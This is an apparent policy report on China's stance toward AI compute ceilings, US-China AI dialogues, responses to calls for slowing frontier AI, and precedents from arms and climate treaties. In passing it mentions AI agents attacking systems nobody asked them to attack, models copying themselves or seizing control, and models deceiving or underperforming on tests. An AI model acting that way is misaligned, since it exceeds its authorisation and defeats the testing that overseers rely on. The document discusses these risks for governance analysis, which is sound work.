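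China officially describes the danger of losing control of AI in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. The risks it lists include AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The revised version of September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The Framework is advisory, so companies can't be punished for breaching it, and a standards committee has much less authority than the State Council. Still, the Framework describes the same scenario that leads Western researchers to propose compute ceilings.

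The minister of state security also published an article on AI risk in 2026. An article by one minister can show that the government is worried, but it doesn't commit the government to a limit.

### The September talks

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Biden's presidency. The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Fudan University commentary (2026) credits that visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

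Chinese and US officials discussed AI again in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the negotiators, and covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later, the commerce ministry said, according to Global Times, that this was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, though the two governments had held AI dialogue before.

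Trump did not expect the summit in Washington to produce any limits. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of 24 September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also". Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" at the meeting that day, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump may have been right that Beijing wasn't seeking new restrictions, but he is a weak source for China's position.

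Two days later both governments published what they had agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight points of consensus, with AI seventh. The White House released a fact sheet, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes. The two versions use different names but are nearly the same in substance.

| | Chinese list | White House fact sheet |
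|---|---|---|
| Name | China-US AI dialogue (中美人工智能对话) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of SI |
| Next round | In November | By November |
| Channel | For AI incidents (人工智能事件) | For "SI incidents" |
| Agreement on terms | None listed | Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two titles probably cover the same subject. But nothing in the Chinese list suggests that Beijing agreed to use that name. When the leaders met again in November, Xinhua's Chinese readout used 超级智能 (super intelligence) for Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI, 人工智能, for Xi's.

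The difference would matter more if the two countries tried to write a limit. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human. A ban on developing "SI" could then cover only systems that don't exist yet or, in the White House's sense, all AI.

At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist asked whether China was changing its position. The journalist suggested that the new mechanism followed the American approach, a narrow arrangement for safety warnings, whereas China had favoured broad, multilateral governance with ethical rules. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said that Beijing was also willing to keep talking through the "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI (人工智能政府间对话). The 2024 talks in Geneva had the same name, so Beijing may see the new dialogue as a continuation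 of them.

### Did the November round take place?

There is no clear evidence that the round of talks due in November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions. A week later the round was still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

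Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese readouts don't describe their meeting as a round of the dialogue. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an announcement of a 23 November event, treats both the dialogue and the channel as work in progress. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November round. The next obvious occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Xi and Trump plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

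Testing before release would be the easiest limit for China and the United States to agree on in the dialogue, because China already requires it for many AI services offered to the public. But the two governments test for different things. A Chinese provider has to show that its chatbot won't produce banned political content, and American officials would learn nothing from that about whether the model can break into a power grid. The governments could share methods for testing hacking ability without agreeing on tests for political content.

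### The Shenzhen meeting

In brief remarks on AI in Shenzhen, Xi called on China and the United States to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could include AI, though neither readout lists its contents.

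BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's Chinese and English readouts contain neither the phrase nor anything equivalent. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its report is not enough to count the guardrails as a Chinese commitment. Even if the phrase is accurate, it could refer only to the incident channel and human control.

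A second reported agreement comes from a named official, Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Xi and Trump had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two versions differ a lot in practice. For example, a ship's defences that automatically shoot down an incoming missile would break the first rule but not the second.

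Either version would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the agreement is missing from both Chinese readouts, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xi's general call for human control is compatible with the agreement, but until a Chinese official confirms it, the reported agreement is evidence only of what Washington believes Beijing accepted.

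### What Xi and Trump told APEC

Xi presented AI differently to the wider Asia-Pacific audience, focusing on growth. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, delivered to business leaders on 18 November, Xi (2026) counted the "large numbers" of large AI models among the region's achievements and called for deeper cooperation on AI. The next day he told the region's leaders that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He wanted stronger digital infrastructure and easier flows of data across borders, according to the text of his remarks. He raised the need for human control with Trump that same afternoon.

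Both messages fit Beijing's position since 2023 that countries should develop AI quickly and keep it safe. But Xi raised the risks with the one government whose developers are ahead of China's, and the opportunities with everyone else. The growth message is less helpful for a compute ceiling, because more infrastructure and wider use both need more computing power.

Trump was much more openly hostile to limits. He told the leaders' session that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" (küreselci) instead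 of "robust".

The two words are easy to confuse in a recording, but "robust" would cover any strict rule, including an American one, while "globalist" would single out international rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also took him to mean global rules. Either way, he would oppose a compute ceiling, since he added that he would not allow AI to be controlled or stifled.

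Trump's position makes China's statements harder to interpret. When one side refuses all new limits, the other can call for safety with little risk of having to give anything up. Xi's support for human control may well be sincere, since the same principle appears in Chinese texts from before Trump's return to office. But nobody in Shenzhen tested that support by proposing a limit that would have required a concession from China.

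### Where scale appears in Chinese rules

The pattern so far is that China accepts limits on use, content, release and control, but not on scale. Four official texts and remarks complicate this pattern.

The 2024 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework recommended registering AI systems once their computing power and reasoning ability reach a certain threshold (算力、推理能力达到一定阈值). Registered systems would need safety protection throughout their life, from design and research to maintenance. The framework gave no number for the threshold, and systems above it would still be legal. But it treated the amount of compute behind a system as a reason to regulate it, including before release.

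The October 2026 draft on technology exports includes a figure of 10²⁶ training operations, but only to help decide which models need an export licence.

At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi himself asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. He was worried about waste, since local governments often invest heavily in the same fashionable industry and end up with idle factories or data centres. A government that tells provinces not to build data centres can clearly restrict compute. But the purpose of such a restriction is to put the chips where developers will use them, so it could increase China's useful computing power.

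The 2025 revision of the Framework also mentions scale, but it means how widely people use a system. It grades risk by this, along with where people use the system and how intelligent it is. A modest chatbot with 300 million users could therefore rank as a bigger risk than a much larger model that only a laboratory uses. This is sensible for fraud and false information, which spread through users, but less useful for loss of control, which a single copy of a very capable model might be enough to cause.

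Other official texts favour more compute. In October 2025, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to building computing infrastructure as well as to monitoring risks. As law, it has more authority than anything in the Framework.

Chinese regulators require companies to register or apply for a licence when they pass a threshold of scale, but have not set a limit beyond which training must stop. Both kinds of rule need the same information about compute. A limit would be much harder for China to accept politically, because it could prevent the country from catching up, while registration only adds some paperwork for companies.

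### Could concern about control extend to scale?

China's rules do not fully cover the dangers that Beijing itself has described. The Framework warns that a model could copy itself and acquire outside resources. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model capable of this with 10²⁷ operations and lets only its own staff use it. The model could still do both from inside the company. The filing rules would not apply because the public has no access, and the ethics measures would apply only if the project fell into one of the listed categories. To deal with this case, Beijing would need a rule that takes effect before release.

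Instead of setting a ceiling, such a rule could require periodic tests during training, stronger protection against theft, or a reliable way to shut the model down. Chinese officials clearly prefer this kind of measure, which lets development continue and suits a government that already inspects its companies closely.

To support a compute ceiling, Beijing would have to accept two further claims. The first is that larger training runs make loss of control more likely. The registration threshold in the 2024 Framework suggests that some Chinese experts already believe something like this. The second is that tests and shutdown systems can't be trusted above a certain scale, which is harder for Beijing to accept because its whole approach to AI safety depends on testing. A serious incident in China, or a dangerous model that deceived a test, would probably do more to persuade Beijing than another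 declaration.

Some Chinese commentary already comes close to the idea of limiting development itself. After the September summit, Diao Daming of Renmin University told China's state radio that the two countries had a responsibility to manage the "pace and direction" (节奏和方向) of AI's development. Diao is a scholar, so the remark isn't policy, though the state broadcaster was willing to air it. Managing the pace could also mean speeding up.

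Even if Beijing accepted that the most capable models were too dangerous to build, it might prefer to limit capability rather than compute. The 2025 Framework already uses a system's level of intelligence to grade risk, and a capability limit would address the danger more directly. However, it would be much harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but to measure capability they would need to agree on a test, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it.

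## How has Beijing answered calls to slow AI down?

The fullest exchange on this question began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress in the most capable AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. The Chinese foreign ministry replied two days later.

### What Amodei proposed

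*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI down. First, AI has begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

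His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

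Amodei adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training". As he summarises them, none of the three steps is a limit on compute.

Amodei's proposals on China are more restrictive. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more than that, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his fear that Chinese developers would then run the risks American ones were trying to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong they could "militarily dominate democracies". To protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wanted action against smuggling, distillation and the remote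 use of data centres outside China.

Chip restrictions are central to the plan. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. But if American companies lead by the six months or so that Scher and colleagues estimated, they could slow down by only that much before Chinese companies caught up. To gain a year or two, they would need either a much longer lead or China's agreement to slow down as well. The restrictions are meant to lengthen the lead, and Anthropic has argued elsewhere that a shortage of compute is what limits Chinese laboratories' ability to keep up.

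The same reasoning is much less attractive to Beijing. The restrictions would slow Chinese developers whether or not China agreed to anything, and they would give American companies time to slow down without losing their lead.

### Three replies, or perhaps two

Guo Jiakun's short reply for the foreign ministry is the most authoritative. Besides warning about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", he said that all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). "For good and for all" is a stock phrase that also appears in the title of China's 2024 capacity-building plan. Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace in these remarks.

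Guo's word "fearmongering" more likely refers to fear of China than to fear of AI escaping control, because he put it next to "confrontation" and because China's own AI Safety Governance Framework warns about loss of control. If so, he was objecting only to how Amodei had described his country, not dismissing Amodei's main reason for slowing down.

The commerce ministry probably didn't reply to Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and cites a Global Times article of 14 September. But the ministry had used almost the same words about the American government's accusations of distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. Castillo and Chan also connect the ministry's comments with those accusations and not with the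 essay. Global Times may have repeated the earlier statement as background. The statement is still an official rejection of a crackdown that Amodei supports, the one on distillation, but it isn't evidence of the ministry's view of slowing AI down.

Global Times was much more direct, though its article is evidence only of mood. *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), published on 13 September, accused Amodei of wanting to hold China back first and negotiate a joint slowdown later. It called talking about global AI safety while containing China a delusion (妄想).

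Despite the article's headline, Global Times accepted that the rapid development of AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control (技术失控危机), and called this a problem for all of humanity. It rejected Amodei's plan on the grounds that China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, so excluding it would make a loss of control more likely and "pacing" of that kind would lose its meaning (丧失意义). This reasoning suggests that Global Times does not oppose all slowdowns.

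| Part of the essay | Foreign ministry, 14 September | Commerce ministry, 9 September | Global Times, 13 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress at the frontier | No position | Not the subject | Meaningless if it excludes China |
| Coordination with China | All parties should work together | Not the subject | Impossible alongside containment |
| Limits on chip sales | Not named, but "confrontation" criticised | "Computing power monopoly" condemned | Rejected |
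| Action on distillation | Not named | Rejected | Rejected |
| A Chinese lead as a danger | Probably the "fearmongering" | Not the subject | Part of a "Cold War playbook" |

### Did any official oppose slowing down as such?

In this exchange, Chinese officials rejected American hostility and the restrictions that came with it, but none took a position for or against slowing down itself.

In his article on AI risk, published around the same time, the head of the Ministry of State Security wanted China to move faster in setting up a system to prevent and manage the security risks of AI, according to Castillo and Chan. China could build such a system faster without slowing its development of AI.

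Guo also had little reason to take a position on the pace of AI development. He was answering the head of a company, and no government had proposed a slowdown. Endorsing one would have committed China to an idea that President Trump had played down the day before, while rejecting it would have undercut Beijing's own statements about keeping AI under human control.

Guo's silence is therefore weak evidence that Beijing is open to a slowdown. A reader could reasonably take it as a polite no, because the 2025 Action Plan, which has more authority than a press conference, calls for faster construction of computing power, and Guo spoke of development. But Beijing has attacked the chip controls by name many times, and its officials can reject a proposal openly when they want to.

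### Commentators who see a trap

Stan describes how Global Times gathered comments from three Chinese researchers for its report of 14 September. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile, and said Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

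All three objections concern Amodei's motives or his treatment of China. Xiao is right about the competition, and readers should bear it in mind when Amodei calls for restrictions on his competitors. But the competition doesn't show that Amodei's warning about uncontrolled AI is wrong.

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, accepts in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) that Amodei really does want to reduce the risk. But he thinks Amodei also wants to turn the slowdown into a cage (牢笼) for Chinese AI, and that Amodei has been quite open about this. According to Hu, AI is still embedded in geopolitics, not the other way round, so people who welcome a slowdown on behalf of humanity should first ask what Washington would do with it.

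Hu also argues against China slowing down, and goes further than the ministries did. In an article from the day before, *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (Hu, 2026), he compares American AI to an enormous brain on an undeveloped body. He argues that the United States has put its effort into computing power and neglected electricity, manufacturing and practical uses, while Chinese AI has developed in banks, factories, power grids and hospitals. On this view, the danger of losing control is largely an American problem.

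This is the weakest part of Hu's case. A model used in a power grid can do more damage if it misbehaves than one confined to a laboratory. Hu also writes that Chinese models are only three to six months behind the best American ones. If so, Chinese developers should expect to face the same dangers a few months later. Hu retired from the editorship in 2021 and speaks for himself, though he has a large audience.

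Li Yuhua, another commentator, compares a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet (鸿门宴), a feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. In *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), Li argues that China would lose either way. If it declined, Americans would accuse it of shirking its responsibility for AI safety. If it accepted, the agreement would probably depend on model testing, computing-power monitoring (算力监控) and third-party checks. American companies already have standards for much of this, which could become the international template and limit how far China could catch up.

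Li also doubts that the American companies want to slow down for safety's sake. He argues that a longer gap between models would give OpenAI more time to earn back its investments and help Musk's xAI catch up. In April, Anthropic agreed to take up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity from Amazon. In May, it took over the entire output of a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. A company expanding this quickly is not proposing to limit its own compute, although it could use the chips to serve customers rather than to train larger models.

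Li's objection is the most relevant of these to a compute ceiling, because any ceiling would need someone to monitor compute. It applies less to an agreement that China helped to write. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China and the United States could check each other's data centres, and the United States has more of them. But Li's objection would still apply to the level of the limit, because good monitoring would enforce an unfair ceiling as reliably as a fair one.

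### Scientists who support limits

Some of China's most senior computer scientists have supported limits on AI. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and published a list of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only Turing Award winner, signed the statement, as did Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who is now also at Tsinghua.

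That red line covers much of what worried Amodei two and a half years later. The scientists also wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. The AI Safety Governance Framework recommended a similar register six months after the meeting. This shows that proposals from such meetings can be close to what Chinese regulators will write down, though it doesn't prove that the scientists persuaded the drafters.

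Yao has some standing with the leadership, since Xi wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work. But he holds no government post that would let him speak for China. Zheng Nanning has also had access to the leadership, having briefed the Politburo in 2025.

The supporters of limits and the commentators who see a trap disagree less than they seem to. The scientists mostly discuss what AI systems should never do, while the commentators discuss who would gain from an agreement. Someone could want a ban on AI that improves itself without approval and still refuse to let the United States write the ban's terms. The 2024 statement called for registration but not for a ceiling on compute.

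### The other appeals

The September essay was one of several appeals to slow or stop AI. It is unclear whether any Chinese official has answered the others. Foreign ministry spokespersons mostly comment on what journalists ask about, as Guo did in September, so even complete silence would be weak evidence of Beijing's view.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Some Chinese scientists signed the statement, but Beijing has not adopted the demand in any of its main texts on AI.

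In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Hu mentions their letter briefly as background to Amodei's essay, noting that Amodei signed it. The letter was addressed to Washington, so Beijing was under no particular pressure to reply. Xinhua's report of Guo's remarks in September mentions the three executives but not the employees.

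Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gave Beijing less to answer because most of it concerns American legislation. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He welcomes the channel for AI incidents that China and the United States announced in September. But he wants Washington to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls", a combination that Chinese commentators had attacked two months earlier.

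According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei had said by early December that he could support only a global freeze on frontier development that included China and that outsiders could verify. This position is compatible with his November essay if Amodei thinks the condition is very unlikely to be met. It is also closer to a compute ceiling than his earlier proposals, because counting chips and monitoring data centres is one of the few practical ways to verify such a freeze.

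### Cooperation with restricted compute

Lizzi Lee asks what cooperation on safety looks like while Washington restricts China's access to compute, a question that is hard to answer under Amodei's plan. Lee also told Castillo and Chan that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it. On this view, the chip controls are already a chokepoint for China.

Some cooperation would still be possible. Two governments can warn each other about incidents or compare testing methods even if one has ten times as many chips. According to Shultz, Amodei himself thinks the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons. None of this would require either side to give up its place in the race. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) describes further, mainly commercial openings, such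 as shared technical rules for AI agents, a patent agreement between Qualcomm and Huawei, and Amazon's sale of a Chinese model through its cloud service.

An agreement on pace is much harder to combine with the restrictions. According to Li, Amodei compared a speed limit on frontier AI to the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons. The comparison supports him in one respect, since Washington and its allies kept strict controls on technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout those talks. But the Soviet Union could build its missiles without American parts, while Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips, so the export controls directly affect what the two sides would be negotiating.

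American writers disagree about whether more pressure would help. Goldstein and Salib argue that Washington must be ready to threaten China with trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides. Bauschard warns that Beijing might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting before it became permanent, for example against Taiwan. Pressure would work best if Beijing believed that Washington would lift it in return for an agreement. Amodei's plan makes that hard to believe, because he presents the chip restrictions as a way to stay ahead of China and doesn't offer to lift them in return for its cooperation.

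## What does China's record on other ceilings suggest?

China at first resisted international limits on nuclear tests, nuclear arsenals, greenhouse gases and refrigerants. It later accepted limits on tests, greenhouse gases and refrigerants, once it had enough of what was being limited or had won terms that left it room to grow. It still refuses to limit its nuclear arsenal.

### Nuclear testing

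On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but still allowed them underground. All three had already tested many nuclear weapons. China had not yet built one, and in 1959 the Soviet Union had stopped helping it to do so.

Beijing had warned Moscow not to take on obligations on China's behalf, and it denounced the treaty as soon as the text was ready. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) repeats the charge that the treaty was "a big fraud" meant to consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly and "tie up the hands and feet" of everyone else.

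China also made a counter-proposal that all countries stop making, testing and storing nuclear weapons and destroy the ones they had. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises it in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to the world's heads of government on 2 August, in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed. One of the first steps would have been an end to all tests, "including underground nuclear tests". The proposal's terms were much stricter than the treaty's and would have stopped China's own programme. But Washington and Moscow were never likely to agree, so Beijing risked very little by making the offer.

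China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. In 1986 it announced that it would not test there again. It never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but with this announcement it accepted the treaty's main rule in practice.

Negotiations on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban underground tests as well, began in January 1994. China took part throughout and carried out six more tests during the talks. It conducted the last on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) presented the moratorium as a response to the appeals of countries without nuclear weapons and as a step towards disarmament. It also noted that China had by then "established a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force".

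On 24 September 1996, China became the second country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, after the United States (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). It had given up its demand for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions in exchange for a clause that lets a review conference, held every ten years, consider allowing them.

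Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which can't enter into force until both do. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), Fu Cong, then head of the ministry's arms control department and later ambassador to the UN, said that American talk of resuming tests made Chinese ratification "extremely difficult", but that China was keeping to its moratorium. The United States now alleges that China has resumed testing. Officials from the two countries met quietly during 2026 to discuss the allegation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

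### Nuclear arsenals

The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons by treaty for more than half a century. The last treaty, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. The treaty lapsed in February 2026. Trump had rejected a Russian offer to extend it and wanted a new treaty that included China.

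In 2020 the United States was already pressing China to join nuclear arms control talks. The United States and Russia then had about 6,000 warheads each, including retired ones, and China had roughly 300, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. On 8 July of that year, Fu said China "will be happy to participate the next day" if the United States came down to China's level (CNN, 2020). That would have meant giving up about 95 per cent of US warheads, and Fu added that he knew it wouldn't happen.

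In the Kommersant interview that October, Fu said the gap was so large that there was no "fair and equitable basis" for China to negotiate. He also defended China's secrecy about the size of its arsenal. A country with 300 warheads has much more reason than one with 6,000 to worry that a rival who can count them will find and destroy most of them in a first strike. American missile defences made the problem worse because they could stop some of the warheads that survived.

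In the same interview, Fu said that China had the money and technology to expand its nuclear forces and had chosen not to. Its stockpile of warheads has roughly doubled since then. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and finds that its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. Even with 1,000 warheads in 2030, China would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now.

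China's official position on nuclear arms reductions has barely changed. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from the State Council Information Office, says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make "drastic and substantive reductions", and that all nuclear states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It doesn't say how large a reduction would make them ripe. On 16 October 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called it unfair, unreasonable and impossible (不公平、不合理，也不可能) to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage.

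There were some signs of change the same autumn. Atwood and Winkie reported on 6 October that the American and Chinese governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). Such visits would be a real change after Fu's defence of secrecy. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They set no limits on arsenals, but the Arms Control Association points out that Xi's statement that day left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

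Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, so that would have left it with about 1,700, nearly three times as many as China. If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing has moved far from Fu's demand for equal numbers. But there is only Trump's word for it, and Mao had repeated the refusal five weeks earlier.

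The closest nuclear parallel to a national freeze is a proposed treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in warheads. Each country would keep its existing stock. Beijing supports such a treaty in the white paper, but only if all the key countries take part and only through the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and has been deadlocked over the treaty for decades. China is the only one of the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that hasn't announced a halt to its own production for weapons.

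### Greenhouse gases

At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, rich countries wanted China and other large developing countries to make emissions commitments that outsiders could check. The existing treaty, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, had capped only developed countries' emissions.

China overtook the United States in total emissions around 2006, but it was still poorer, and its emissions per person were about a third of the American figure. Beijing argued that the countries that had grown rich by burning coal and oil should cut first. This is the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the 1992 climate convention, and it resembles China's later argument about the right to development.

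Shortly before the conference, China had offered to reduce its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of economic output, by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. This kind of target doesn't cap emissions. If an economy triples in size while its carbon intensity falls by 45 per cent, its emissions still rise by 65 per cent.

Participants in the final talks reported that Chinese negotiators opposed even a target for rich countries to cut their own emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. Combined with a proposed target to halve the world's emissions by the same year, it would have fixed how much developing countries could emit, which implied a ceiling for China that it had never agreed to. The conference ended with a short accord that contained neither target and set no binding caps.

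China then tightened its targets in stages, and chose each of them itself:

- In 2014, in a joint announcement with President Obama, Xi said that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030.
- In 2020 he pledged a peak before 2030 and carbon neutrality before 2060, as Scientific American's *Can China's Emissions Plan Change the World's Climate Future?* recalls.
- In September 2025 he promised to cut all greenhouse gases to 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *What does China's new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate action?* (2025).

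The 2035 goal is China's first absolute limit on emissions. Its earlier targets depended on economic growth, as UN DCO's *From Baku to Belém* explains. Inquirer's *In first, China unveils specific emissions targets* (2025) reports that emissions probably peaked in 2025, the year of the pledge, so China accepted a ceiling about when it expected to stop needing to emit more. The goal is modest. ESG Today's *China Sets its First-Ever Absolute Emissions Reduction Goal* contrasts it with Australia's target of a 62–70 per cent cut by the same year, and notes that China produces nearly 30 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. Beijing also hasn't said how high the peak is, and a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035.

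### Refrigerant gases

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They replaced older gases called HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer. HFCs don't damage it, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. From 2009, several island states, and then the United States, Canada and Mexico, proposed phasing down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

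China made more HFCs than any other country, and its own use was growing quickly as more families bought air conditioners. American companies held important patents on the newest replacements. Together with India and Brazil, China argued that HFCs belonged in the climate talks because they don't harm ozone. Rich countries also carried most of the obligations in those talks.

Xi dropped this objection in June 2013, when he and Obama agreed to use the Montreal Protocol. The Kigali Amendment, which governments adopted on 15 October 2016, set different timetables for different groups of countries.

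| | Most rich countries | China and most developing countries | India and some other hot countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years for HFCs | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Extra allowance, as a share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 10% cut in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 | Freeze in 2028 |
| Last step | 85% cut by 2036 | 80% cut by 2045 | 85% cut by 2047 |

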